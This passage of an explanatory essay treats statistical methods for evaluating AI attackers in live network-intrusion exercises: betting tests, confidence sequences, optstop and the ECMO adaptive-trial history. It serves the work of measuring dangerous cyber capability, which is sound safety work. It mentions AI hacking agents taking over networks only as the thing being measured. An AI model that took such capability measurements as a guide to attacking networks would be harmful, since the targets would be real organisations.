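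So organisers may declare the attacker's rate above 20% as soon as the wealth reaches 20. At any point in the first 21 matches, reaching 20 takes as many wins as reaching Wald's upper bound of 18, so four straight wins, which raise the wealth to 39, are again enough. But they do not need a lower bound, a maximum or a schedule, and they can pause the series, extend it or run out of money without affecting the false positive rate.

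### Matches do not have to be identical

If the attacker's chance of winning the next match is *p*, that match multiplies the wealth on average by

2.5*p* + 0.625(1 − *p*) = 0.625 + 1.875*p*.

This equals 1 when *p* = 0.2 and is less than 1 when *p* is smaller. The proof of Ville's inequality therefore works as long as *p*, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 20% under the null hypothesis. *p* can be 20% in the first match, 5% in the second and 12% in the third, and it can depend on earlier results, for example because the defending team has learned from them. The organisers can also change the stake between matches, provided they fix it before the next match begins.

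The fixed design also has part of this protection. Lowering the attacker's chance of winning some matches can only make eight wins in 21 less likely, so the design's false positive rate stays below 4.3%.

Neither design tests whether the average success rate is above 20%. Suppose the attacker first plays five matches against a weak team, with a 50% chance of winning each, and then 16 against a strong team, with a 10% chance. Its average success rate is 19.5%, but the wealth has a 19% chance of reaching 20 during the first five matches. If it does, organisers who mix strong and weak teams can conclude only that the attacker's chance of winning was above 20% in at least one match.

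### The price in power

With at most 21 matches, the bet detects an attacker with a 50% win rate 80.1% of the time, about ten percentage points less than the fixed design. Its false positive rate is 2.9%, well below the permitted 5%.

de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, derive an equation that shows where the unused part goes. In the running example, 1.1 points go to overshoot, as in Wald's test. Another 1.0 point goes to series that still have some wealth after 21 matches but have not reached 20. Ville's inequality allows for the possibility that these series will reach 20 later, even if the organisers have no intention of playing on.

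Organisers who commit to a maximum number of trials can therefore lower the threshold. De la Peña and colleagues give an example that tests a success rate of 50% against 60% with at most 150 trials. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 13.2 in that example raises power from 64% to 71%. For the running example, exact calculation allows a threshold of 13.6, so three straight wins are enough.

| Rule, with at most 21 matches | False positive rate | Power | Average matches at 50% |
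|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a wealth of 20 | 2.9% | 80.1% | 12.4 |
| Stop at a wealth of 13.6 | 4.8% | 83.4% | 10.9 |
| Looks after 7, 14 and 21 matches | 4.7% | 90.8% | 15.1 |
| Fixed threshold of 8 in 21 | 4.3% | 90.5% | 15.6 |

The lower threshold recovers only a third of the lost power. The rest is lost because the required wealth stays the same throughout the series, which makes it relatively easy to stop early and hard to stop late. After 20 matches, the bet with a wealth threshold of 20 requires nine wins, while the fixed design requires eight.

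With a threshold of 13.6, the organisers also lose the freedom to extend, because playing on to a 25th match would push the false positive rate above 5%. With a threshold of 20 they could continue, and the power would exceed 90% after 29 matches. A betting test makes most sense if the organisers do not know how many matches they can play. If the budget is fixed at 21 matches, the planned looks are better.

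### Giving partial credit

Pass/fail scoring hides near misses in robot trials too. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, a paper for the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, introduced a betting test called N-SCORE that accepts any score between 0 and 1. After each pair of trials, the wealth changes by the factor

1 + ξ × (new controller's score − old controller's score),

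where ξ is a stake between 0 and 1. The researchers declare the new controller better when the wealth reaches 1/α. If it is no better on average, the expected factor is at most 1 whatever the shared success rate is, so Ville's inequality applies. Betting tests can also handle an unknown rate by running a separate game against each possible value and reporting the lowest wealth, as *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes.

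N-SCORE chooses each stake based on the earlier results. It raises the stake when the new controller keeps scoring higher and lowers it when the lead alternates, because a gain followed by an equal loss reduces the wealth. With a stake of 0.6, for example, the two results multiply the wealth by 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. A badly chosen stake slows the test but cannot make it invalid.

The researchers replayed stored results from ten tasks. Each task compared a controller that had broad earlier training to one trained from scratch for that task. The five tasks on real robots had 500 trials in total, and the five simulated ones had 2,000. Scores reflected how many subtasks the robot had completed.

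| Trials needed | Fixed number | STEP, pass/fail | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

Partial-credit scoring settled two of the real-robot tasks that pass/fail scoring left undecided after 50 trials per controller. The saving in trials on real robots is 43%, although the paper's caption gives 50%. An older betting method by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas did slightly better than N-SCORE on real robots, with 260 trials, so the gain there came from partial credit, not from N-SCORE's way of choosing stakes.

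In another replay, N-SCORE ranked four controllers after 1,420 of about 2,560 real-robot trials. The appendix of *Beyond Binary Success* reports that STEP, applied to pass/fail scores from the same runs, used 1,979 trials and still could not tell two of the controllers apart.

In an intrusion match, the most obvious score is the share of the attack completed, such as 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. Another is the time before the defending team detects the attacker, divided by the length of the match. Used alone, this second score would give full marks to an attacker that did nothing, because the defenders would have nothing to detect. Counting the steps completed before detection avoids that problem. The organisers would have to fix the scoring, including the weight of each measure, before the first match, because someone who chooses the weights afterwards can make almost any attacker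 look better.

Partial credit also changes the claim that the test supports. The running example's bet allows partial credit if each match multiplies the wealth by 1 + 1.875 × (score − 0.2), which still gives 2.5 for a full success and 0.625 for a complete failure. An attacker that gets halfway in every match and never finishes would reach a wealth of 20 after seven matches. The organisers could say that its average score is above 0.2, but they would have no evidence that it can take over the network. Partial credit seems more useful for finding out whether an attacker has improved than for deciding whether it is dangerous.

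### An attacker with and without a tool

Suppose the organisers want to know whether a new hacking tool helps an attacker. They run two matches on identical copies of a network, one with the tool and one without. Defenders learn from an attack, so a different team defends in each match, and a coin toss decides which team faces the tool. The attacker is therefore equally likely to meet the weaker team with or without the tool, so if the tool makes no difference, the expected difference between the two scores is zero.

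The organisers score each match as a success or a failure and use N-SCORE's formula with a fixed stake of 0.6:

- only the attacker with the tool succeeds: multiply by 1.6;
- only the attacker without it succeeds: multiply by 0.4;
- both succeed or both fail: no change.

Suppose ten pairs (20 matches) produce five results in the tool's favour, one against it and four that leave the wealth unchanged. The wealth is then 1.6⁵ × 0.4 = 4.2, far short of the required 20. Even six results in the tool's favour and none against would give only 16.8.

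Such a short series is unlikely to succeed. If the tool raises the attacker's success rate from 20% to 50% and the two results in a pair are independent, 40% of pairs favour the tool, 10% go against it and the rest are ties. A stake of 0.6 maximises long-run growth at these rates, but the wealth reaches 20 within ten pairs only 3.6% of the time. Staking everything on each pair raises this to 20%, because five favourable pairs multiply the wealth by 32. But a single pair that goes against the tool before then reduces the wealth to zero, which makes a positive result impossible.

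The betting test only partly explains the low power. A fixed rule for ten pairs, which requires the attacker with the tool to lead by at least five successes, would detect the improvement 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of at least four would be too lenient, since two equally good attackers with a 50% success rate would produce one 5.8% of the time. By the usual normal approximation, 90% power takes about 42 pairs, or 84 matches. That is four times as many matches as it takes to test one attacker against a 20% threshold, because luck affects both sides of the comparison and each pair uses two matches.

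Close pairing can reduce this number, because two versions of the attacker that face the same difficulties will often succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the attacker with the tool succeeds whenever the one without it does. Then 30% of pairs favour the tool and none go against it, and a gambler who stakes everything needs about 17 pairs on average.

The appendix of *Beyond Binary Success* warns that correlation within pairs can undermine the error guarantee, and suggests keeping only one randomly chosen result from each pair, which would discard half of the matches. The warning applies to STEP, which assumes the two results are independent when it calculates the chance of each score. It seems too cautious for N-SCORE's bet, because the bet's expected value depends only on the average difference between the scores, not on how they vary together. Organisers who use the bet can therefore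 pair their matches closely and keep all the results.

Partial credit might also help, but not enough to fit the comparison into 21 matches. If the tool always got the attacker exactly a quarter of the attack further, the comparison would need 14 pairs (28 matches) even at the maximum stake, since 1.25¹³ is 18.2 and 1.25¹⁴ is 22.7.

A betting test at least lets organisers spread the cost over several exercises. If the first exercise ends with a wealth of 4.2, a second that tests the same claim can start there instead of at 1. With a stake of 0.6, four more pairs in the tool's favour and none against would bring the wealth to 27. The organisers would have to count every exercise they run, including those that go badly for the tool.

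## Poker matches and AISI's optstop: stopping when the estimate is precise enough

In January 2017, four professional poker players began a 120,000-hand match at a Pittsburgh casino against Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Spice's *Upping the Ante* had announced the number of hands, the 20-day schedule and the $200,000 prize pool before the match began. After nine days and 49,240 hands, Carnegie Mellon reported that Libratus led by $459,154 in chips. Play continued as planned, and Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead.

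Organisers use a match like this to estimate how much one side wins per hand, and could in principle stop once the estimate is precise enough. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses Libratus as an example of the alternative, a fixed budget that organisers use in full however early the result becomes clear. It reports that Libratus won 0.147 big blinds per hand, with 99.98% statistical significance. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

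The result probably wasn't clear early on. The reported significance implies a standard error of about 0.04 big blinds per hand after 120,000 hands, or about 0.06 after 49,240. Libratus's lead at that point, on day nine, was 0.093 big blinds per hand. That is roughly 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

Libratus won about twice as much per hand after day nine as before. The difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, so it could be luck, but both sides also changed during the match. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, a program patched three weaknesses in Libratus's strategy every night, and the professionals studied together throughout the event. The final average therefore covers several versions of Libratus, playing opponents who were learning to play against it.

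### Subtracting known luck

Much of the noise in a poker result comes from the luck of the cards. AIVAT, an older method, subtracts the part of this luck that an evaluator can calculate. AV-AIVAT ("anytime-valid AIVAT") extends it so that the evaluator can validly stop at any time.

The correction applies whenever something random happens with known probabilities, such as the deal or a randomised choice by the player under evaluation. The evaluator estimates how much each possible outcome is worth to that player, subtracts the value of the outcome that occurred, and adds the average value of all the possible outcomes. In symbols,

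Y = X + Σ_h [ Σ_a p_h(a) × v(h, a) − v(h, A_h) ].

X is the player's payoff in one hand and Y is the corrected payoff. The outer sum covers every correctable moment *h* in the hand. At each one, p_h(a) is the known probability of outcome *a*, v(h, a) is its estimated value, and A_h is the outcome that occurred.

Suppose good and bad cards are equally likely, and the evaluator estimates that good cards are worth 3 big blinds and bad cards −1. These estimates average 1. If the player gets good cards and wins 4, the corrected payoff is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. If the player gets bad cards and loses 2, the corrected payoff is −2 + 1 − (−1) = 0.

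Each bracket in the formula averages zero, because the average is calculated with the same probabilities that determine the outcome. The correction therefore leaves the player's expected payoff unchanged, even if the value estimates are poor. Better estimates remove more noise, and evaluators can improve them during the match as long as they set the estimates for each hand before it starts. In simulations of Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, the median number of hands needed to reach the tightest precision target was 2,280 with estimates updated using earlier hands, 3,078 with fixed estimates and 1,786 with perfect ones.

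The evaluator has to leave the opponent's decisions uncorrected, since the probabilities behind them are unknown.

Li and colleagues applied AV-AIVAT to 71,439 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, the game Libratus played. The hands came from 15 configurations of language-model agents, each of which played one long series against the same strong poker program. The correction reduced the variance of the results by a median factor of 54.

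### Two kinds of confidence sequence

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at a sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence provides an interval after every hand, and all of these intervals together contain the true value with 95% probability:

P(every interval contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α.

The evaluator can therefore check the interval after every hand and stop once it is narrow enough. AV-AIVAT uses two versions of the interval. The asymptotic version adapts to how much the results vary, but its 95% guarantee is approximate and becomes reliable only after many hands. The exact version is valid from the first hand, provided the evaluator can prove that no corrected payoff will exceed some limit B.

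| | Asymptotic | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the payoffs | their observed variation | their observed variation and the limit B |
| Guarantee | approximate | valid after any number of hands, if B is correct |
| Median reduction in hands needed for ±1 big blind | 74-fold | 1.37-fold |

The limit B causes most of the difference between the two reductions. Li and colleagues build the exact interval from bets like those in the robot tests and cap the stakes, so one hand can narrow the interval only so much. After *t* hands, its half-width is at least

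4B × ln(2/α) / t.

They set B at 200 big blinds, the most a player could lose in one hand. With α = 5%, the minimum half-width after t hands is 2,951/t, so reaching ±1 big blind takes at least 2,951 hands, even with luck removed.

The correction can even widen the exact interval, because each adjustment could push a payoff further from zero. In Leduc hold'em, no raw payoff can exceed 13 chips, but the proven limit for corrected payoffs is 117. Li and colleagues have no such proven limit for the full game. They observed no corrected payoff above 154 big blinds, but one from a later hand could exceed 200. They therefore call the 1.37-fold figure descriptive, meaning that it shows when the calculation would have stopped but does not carry the guarantee.

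The precision target also matters because ±1 big blind is nearly seven times Libratus's winning margin, so an evaluator who stopped there could not have told whether Libratus was better than the professionals. At ±0.5 big blinds, the asymptotic version needed a median of 56.5 corrected hands, which would cost about $4 to $17 at the $0.07 to $0.30 per hand that Li and colleagues report. Without the correction, none of the 15 agents reached that precision in the 4,028 to 5,000 hands available.

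### False claims from watching an ordinary interval

To measure the harm from peeking, Li and colleagues shifted each agent's corrected payoffs to average zero, then drew 2,000 simulated series of 5,000 hands each from the shifted payoffs. A simulated evaluator calculated an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and claimed a difference as soon as the interval excluded zero. This happened in 1,227 series (61%), although there was no true difference. Half of these claims came within 59 hands.

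They recalculated the intervals at the points where the evaluator had stopped. The exact confidence sequence still included zero in all 1,227 cases, and the asymptotic version did in 1,226. This is a lenient check, because it tests the confidence sequences only at another method's stopping points. When the asymptotic version was used on its own for 5,000 hands, it produced false claims in 10.4% of the series, twice the permitted rate.

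Another simulation treated each agent separately. The asymptotic version's average false positive rate was 12.4% with corrected payoffs and 1.8% with raw ones (the second figure is calculated by subtraction from the reported averages). The 74-fold saving therefore comes from comparing raw results, for which the interval was very cautious, with corrected results, for which it was wrong too often. Some saving would almost certainly remain if both error rates were 5%, but Li and colleagues do not report how much.

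When the researchers added 0.2 big blinds to every hand, the asymptotic version detected the advantage in every series, after a median of 173 hands. With 0.1 big blinds, it did so in 81% of them, after a median of about 960 hands. Libratus's margin lies between the two, so a good correction might have shortened its match from 120,000 hands to hundreds. But the simulations drew other players' hands independently, while both sides in the Libratus match kept changing.

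### Twenty-one matches are too few for the asymptotic version

The asymptotic interval's width is proportional to the observed standard deviation. If an attacker loses its first five matches, the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at a 0% success rate. An attacker with a 20% success rate loses its first five matches 33% of the time. Li and colleagues avoid such errors by ignoring the first 30 hands, but a series of 21 matches would end before a 30-match waiting period did.

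Their exact version doesn't help much either. For scores between 0 and 1, its half-width is at least 7.38/t after t matches, which is ±35 percentage points after 21.

Organisers can do better with a confidence sequence designed for pass/fail results. For every possible success rate *p*, they calculate the average probability of the results over all rates from 0 to 100% and divide it by their probability at *p*. They exclude *p* once this ratio reaches 20. The ratio is an e-value, so the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being excluded. With *k* successes in *n* matches, a rate stays in the interval if

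C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) > 1 / (20(n + 1)).

After eight successes in 21 matches, the interval runs from about 13% to 69%, compared with 18% to 62% for the ordinary 95% interval.

When organisers want a precise estimate, being free to stop at any time means running many more matches. For an attacker that wins half its matches, an ordinary interval reaches ±10 percentage points after about 96 matches, but this confidence sequence takes about 274. Organisers who know how precise the estimate must be should therefore consider a fixed number of matches, or a few planned looks at the results.

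### Which luck an intrusion exercise could subtract

Organisers know the probabilities of any random choices they make themselves, so they can correct for the results. For example, they might toss a coin before each match to decide whether the attacker starts inside or outside the network.

Suppose they estimate that the attacker succeeds 60% of the time from inside and 20% from outside, for an average of 40%. A success from inside then scores 1 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, and a failure scores −0.2. A success from outside scores 1.2, and a failure scores 0.2. If the estimates are right, the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.20, so 21 matches are as informative as about 25 with unadjusted scores.

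That is a 1.2-fold reduction in variance, compared with 54-fold in poker, because most of the uncertainty remains after the coin toss. If the organisers had the two estimates the wrong way round, the variance would rise to 0.36, and 21 matches would be only as informative as 14. Playing half the matches from each starting position is a simpler way to get the same benefit, and it needs no estimates.

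Organisers have more scope to correct for luck in the attacker's own choices. A language model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities that its developer can record. In principle, organisers could use those probabilities to adjust for a lucky choice of command. But they would also have to estimate how much each command changes the chance of taking over the network, which is much harder than estimating the value of a poker hand.

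Organisers cannot correct for the decisions of a human defending team in this way, because nobody knows how likely the defenders were to act differently, and guessing would bias the result. Suppose the attacker succeeds 10% of the time if the defenders notice an alarm and 80% if they miss it. The organisers assume that the defenders notice half the time, but they actually notice 70% of the time. The assumed average success rate is 45% and the true one is 31%, so the correction adds 14 percentage points to the attacker's estimated success rate. Playing more matches would not remove this error.

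### How optstop decides when to stop

AISI has its own tool for stopping when an estimate is precise enough, a free software package called optstop, but built it for unattended tests. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces the package and reports that some evaluations of the newest models now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the statistics and the tests.

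An evaluation typically gives a model many tasks and repeats each one several times. optstop can end the repetitions of a single task once the estimate of the model's success rate on that task is precise enough. It can also end a whole group of tasks, such as one model's attempts at one benchmark, once the estimate of the group's average success rate is precise enough. The group estimate comes from a hierarchical model, which assumes that success rates differ between tasks but are related. If a task has few repetitions, the hierarchical model moves the task's estimated success rate towards the group's average.

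Two rules can end the sampling at either level:

- **Precision:** the credible interval is narrower than a width the evaluator chose. The main tests used 97% intervals and a width of 5 percentage points, or ±2.5.
- **Stabilisation:** the interval has almost stopped narrowing. optstop fits a straight line to the most recent widths and stops if the slope is close to zero and is not becoming steeper.

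If neither rule applies, the evaluation runs to its planned end. A safeguard delays stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%. By default, it multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and requires a slope five times closer to zero. The evaluator must present the tasks in random order, because early results would be misleading if the easy tasks came first.

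### Savings on public benchmarks

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of scoring with low, medium and high performance. The pass/fail tests used mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The other tests used WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, and varied the model's performance by limiting the length of its answers. Each setting had about 200 tasks, each repeated ten times, for roughly 2,000 trials.

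| Scoring | Average saving in trials | Range | Average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 73% | 59–84% | 0.006 |
| Ratings from 0 to 10 | 75% | 57–92% | 0.001 |
| Continuous scores | 95% | 93–97% | 0.011 |

These savings are hypothetical because Pilditch ran optstop in "shadow mode", in which it records when it would have stopped but lets every trial run. This allows a direct comparison between the shortened result and the full one. Some of the agreement is automatic, though, because the full result includes all the trials in the shortened one.

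Much of the saving also reflects the size of the original plan. When Pilditch took fixed samples as small as optstop's, in 100 random orders, their averages came within 1.7 percentage points of the full result for pass/fail scores and 0.3 for continuous ones. So 2,000 trials were far more than the target precision required. An evaluator who had known this could have planned fewer, but optstop is useful because evaluators usually don't know it. AISI acknowledges that smaller designs may save fewer trials, but says even a few can be worth saving when each is long and expensive.

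The number of trials needed depends heavily on the chosen width. In a separate test with 1,500 planned trials, optstop used 608 with a target width of 5 percentage points and 117 with a target of 20.

A live exercise would need a much looser precision target, because a 97% interval of ±2.5 percentage points takes about 1,900 matches, assuming a 50% success rate and identical matches.

### A narrow interval can be wrong

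optstop's precision rule promises a narrow interval, which may still miss the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, success rates varied moderately between tasks, and intervals with a stated probability of 94% contained the true average only about 80% of the time. That simulation used fixed sample sizes, so early stopping did not cause the shortfall.

The rules also do not limit the false positive rate. Because optstop has no null hypothesis, organisers cannot calibrate it the way Pfizer calibrated its thresholds. They could use it to report that an attacker's success rate is probably between two values, but not to promise a false positive rate of 5%.

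Arviv and colleagues list similar precision and diminishing-returns rules for their group-sequential method, but say that its guarantees hold whatever the user's reason for stopping, because they widen the intervals to allow for repeated looks at the data. Organisers who need a guarantee can likewise combine a precision rule with a confidence sequence, but the series will usually be longer.

A precision rule also stops sooner when the results are extreme, because the interval for a success rate is narrowest near 0 and 100%. Suppose organisers start from a uniform prior and stop once the 97% interval is less than 30 percentage points wide. Eleven straight failures would end the series, and an attacker with a 10% success rate has a 31% chance of failing its first eleven attempts. The interval would then run from 0.1% to 29.5%, which includes the true rate. But the observed rate would be 0%,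 and a reader who sees only that number may conclude that the attacker cannot succeed.

### When successes are rare

If an attacker succeeds with probability *p* in every match, the chance of seeing no success in *n* matches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| True success rate | No success in 5 matches | No success in 10 | No success in 21 | Matches for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
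| 1% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 299 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 34% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 11% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 0.9% | 14 |

An attacker that gets into one network in 20 could do great damage if someone ran it against thousands of companies, but it would fail every match in about a third of 21-match series.

AISI's explanation of the stabilisation rule, that "the data has nothing more to tell us" once the interval has stopped changing, can be wrong when every result so far has been the same. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 13.3% after 20 straight failures. A 21st failure lowers it only to 12.7%, but if the attacker then wins its 22nd match, the bound rises to about 19%.

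optstop's default settings make this mistake unlikely in a short series. The stabilisation rule looks at 15 recent widths and demands an almost flat slope, so it would probably never apply within 21 matches. Organisers would have to relax the settings to make the rule useful, and that would bring the problem back. The default rule also lacks a direct test. AISI says the paper validates each rule and safeguard separately, but Pilditch tested stabilisation with a slope threshold 100 times looser than the default and acknowledges that its precise behaviour at the default remains unmeasured.

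Some evidence supports the safeguard for rare successes, although none of the nine main tests triggered it. Even the weakest model in those tests succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested the safeguard on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without it, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, whereas with it, optstop continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. In this test, the safeguard applied at estimated rates below 10%, a more cautious setting than the default of 1%.

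The default would not protect organisers from missing an attacker with a 5% success rate, even if they estimated that rate correctly. In a short series it might never take effect, because a Bayesian estimate that begins with a uniform prior falls below 1% only after 99 straight failures.

Organisers who need to detect rare successes should therefore choose the lowest success rate they care about and play at least the number of matches in the last column before applying a precision rule. For a 10% rate that means 29 matches, more than the 21 in the running example. If they can't play that many, they can report the upper bound alongside the number of successes. After 21 failures, they would then report the success rate as "probably below about 13%" instead of zero.

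## The newborn life-support trials: choosing the next pairing from the results so far

Organisers can use the results so far to choose which defending team plays the next match, as well as to decide when to stop. Medical researchers have long done something similar with patients, usually to give more of them the treatment that seems to be working. Statisticians still argue about one of the first attempts, a trial that put 11 newborn babies on a life-support machine and one on conventional care.

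### Eleven babies and one

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) takes over the work of the lungs. A machine draws blood from a vein, adds oxygen and returns it to the aorta. By 1985 several hospitals had reported that at least 80% of newborns with severe lung failure survived on ECMO. Doctors put their chance of survival without it at 20% or less. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, points out that these studies had no control group treated at the same time.

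Robert Bartlett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan wanted a proper comparison, but they had ethical objections to splitting babies evenly once one treatment looked better. They chose a rule called randomised play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn:

1. Start with one ball for each treatment.
2. For each new baby, draw a ball, give that treatment and put the ball back.
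3. If the baby survives, add a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, add a ball for the other one.

The first baby was assigned to ECMO and survived, so ECMO then had two of the three balls. The second was assigned to conventional care and died, which gave ECMO three of four. The next eight all received ECMO and survived, completing the planned ten. Two more babies then received ECMO and survived.

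Given these outcomes, the chance of drawing exactly this sequence for the first ten babies was

1/2 × 1/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 10/11 = 1/22, or 4.5%.

A lopsided split of some kind was much more likely than that. If the true survival rates had been 80% with ECMO and 20% without, the urn would have assigned at most one of the ten babies to conventional care about 16% of the time.

### Why one control was not enough

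A single death is very weak evidence about conventional care. Even if 95% of such babies survived on it, a single baby would have a 5% chance of dying, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the survival rate was 95%. For ECMO, 11 survivors out of 11 gave a lower bound of 76%, so the two treatments could have been equally good. The one baby who received conventional care was also the most severely ill in the study.

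The p-value depended on how the analyst treated the urn. Ware quotes an exact figure of 5.1%, calculated by the statistician L. J. Wei. One can reproduce it by keeping the outcomes in their actual order and calculating how often the urn would have given ECMO to all 11 survivors. The probability is 1/26 that it would do so and give the baby who died conventional care, and 1/78 that it would give all 12 babies ECMO, for a total of 5.1%. Counting only the treatment sequence that occurred gives 3.8%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples that ignores the urn, gives 8.3%.

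Bayesian analysis doesn't avoid the problem. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) re-analysed the data from the 12 babies and found a 99% probability that ECMO was better if the prior ruled out the treatments being equally effective, but 86% if the prior gave that a 50% chance.

Ware and his colleague Michael Epstein also criticised the goal of the trial. Its planners had calculated that with ten babies they would identify the better treatment at least 95% of the time if the survival rates differed by 40 percentage points. But if the treatments were equally good, they would still declare ECMO better half the time, which Ware and Epstein counted as a 50% false positive rate. In a published comment on Ware's paper, Donald Berry replied that such error rates average over results that might have occurred but did not. He thought that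 the trial and the historical records together were already ample evidence for ECMO, and that assigning more babies to conventional care was unethical.

### The Boston and UK trials

Ware's group in Boston did assign more. They randomized babies in blocks of four, two to each treatment, until either group had its fourth death. Every baby after that would receive the other treatment. The fourth death on conventional care came when 19 babies had enrolled, and the next 20 all received ECMO. The trial ended with the 28th ECMO survivor, the number needed for significance at the one-sided 5% level.

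| Trial | How babies were assigned | Survived with ECMO | Survived with conventional care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, published 1985 | urn | 11 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| Boston, first phase | random blocks of four | 9 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| Boston, second phase | everyone to ECMO | 19 of 20 | no babies |
| UK, 1993–1995 | random throughout | 68% | 41% |

Some of Ware's colleagues argued that he should have continued to randomise, because the second phase had no babies on conventional care to compare with. The proportion of babies born at another hospital rose from 4 of 9 in the first-phase ECMO group to 15 of 20 in the second phase. All four babies who died on conventional care were among the five in that group born elsewhere. This shift towards babies born elsewhere probably made ECMO look worse, but the opposite shift would have made it look better than it was.

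The Boston planners had assumed that 20% of babies would survive on conventional care, but 60% did. The Michigan trial could hardly have revealed such an error with only one control. Ware notes that a fixed trial with ten babies per group would have been large enough to detect the difference he expected. He rejected it because eight or more of the conventional group might die, though his own design also ended up giving conventional care to ten babies.

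The UK trial did not use earlier results to decide which treatment the next baby received. All five ECMO centres agreed to offer the treatment to newborns only within the trial, which enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals. Survival was 27 percentage points higher with ECMO, according to Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)*. In two groups of about equal size, that gap is nearly four standard errors. A monitoring group advised ending the trial early because ECMO was clearly ahead, and Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2001) found in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* that the survival advantage remained at age four.

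Roberts reports in *Economic evaluation and randomised controlled trial of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* that babies assigned to ECMO in this trial moved to one of five specialist centres, while the others stayed where they were. The trial therefore compared two policies, and some of the benefit may have come from the centres' other care. But its results were much harder to dispute than those of the US trials. Two of this trial's investigators, Macrae and Field (2016), write in *Our study 20 years on* that the poor quality of the US trials had held back the spread of ECMO.

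Organisers who compare two attackers can repeat the Michigan mistake by giving nearly every match to the attacker that wins early. They will then know its success rate fairly well but have almost no results from the other attacker to compare it with.

### Steering patients when conditions drift

Statisticians call such designs response-adaptive randomisation. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the ECMO controversy discouraged the use of these designs for about 20 years. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) blames the urn rule in particular, because its allocations vary so much. In 10,000 simulated trials the size of the UK one, the urn rule assigned more babies to conventional care than to ECMO in 114, while a less variable adaptive rule never did.

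Most newer trials use some form of Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. It assigns the next patient to each treatment with a probability equal to the current posterior probability that the treatment is best. If two attackers have played five matches each, and the first has won four and the second has won one, Thompson sampling with uniform priors gives the first a 96% chance of getting the next match.

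I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial, applies this idea separately to patients with different biomarkers, which are measurable features of a tumour. If a drug seems to work for one type of tumour, new patients with that type become more likely to receive it. The trial also calculates a predictive probability, here the drug's chance of success in a later trial. A drug "graduates" to further testing if this probability is high enough for some group of patients, and leaves the trial if it is too low for all of them. New drugs can then take its place. Robertson and colleagues regard this process of graduating, dropping and replacing drugs, rather than the steering of patients towards promising ones, as arguably the trial's main feature.

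Critics of steering point out that it can send more patients to the worse treatment. In simulated trials with at most 200 patients, Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling* found that when two treatments are equally good, the probability of getting a given one never settles at 50%. It remains spread roughly evenly between 0 and 100% across trials, so in about one trial in five, one of the treatments has a more than 90% chance of being given to the next patient.

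Drift in the success rate makes the problem worse. Robertson and colleagues report simulations from *Response adaptive designs for binary responses* (2017) with 100 patients, two equally good treatments and an ordinary 5% test. In some, the success rate rose steadily during the trial.

| Aim of the allocation rule | False positive rate, no drift | False positive rate, rise of 24 points |
|---|---|---|
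| Few failures at a fixed power | just above 5% | just above 5% |
| Thompson sampling, moderated | about 9% | almost 15% |
| As many successes as possible | 5% | almost 25% |

The first row is the main argument for adaptive allocation, since drift causes almost no inflation when the rule keeps the groups reasonably balanced. Robertson and colleagues add that the inflation becomes serious only when the drift exceeds about 25 percentage points. That may be reassuring in a drug trial, but a change of this size seems quite possible in a live exercise once defending teams learn or engineers repair the monitoring.

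Suppose two equally strong attackers each play five matches, with a 50% chance of success in each match. A monitoring update then cuts both attackers' chances to 20%, and the first attacker plays eight of the last 11 matches. On average, the first attacker finishes with 4.1 wins in 13 matches (32%) and the second with 3.1 in eight (39%). The second looks better only because it played fewer matches after the update. Comparing the attackers separately before and after the update removes this error, but the second attacker's three later matches provide little data. A re-randomisation test also protects against drift, though it usually reduces power. It repeats the random assignment many times on a computer while keeping the outcomes fixed, as in the calculation that reproduces Wei's p-value.

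### Steering for information

Patients benefit when a trial assigns more of them to the better treatment. An organiser of intrusion exercises has no such reason to favour one attacker or team, and can instead choose the match they would learn the most from.

Many rating systems put both sides on a single scale of strength, where the difference between them is the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). One match with success probability *p* then carries information

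*p*(1 − *p*)

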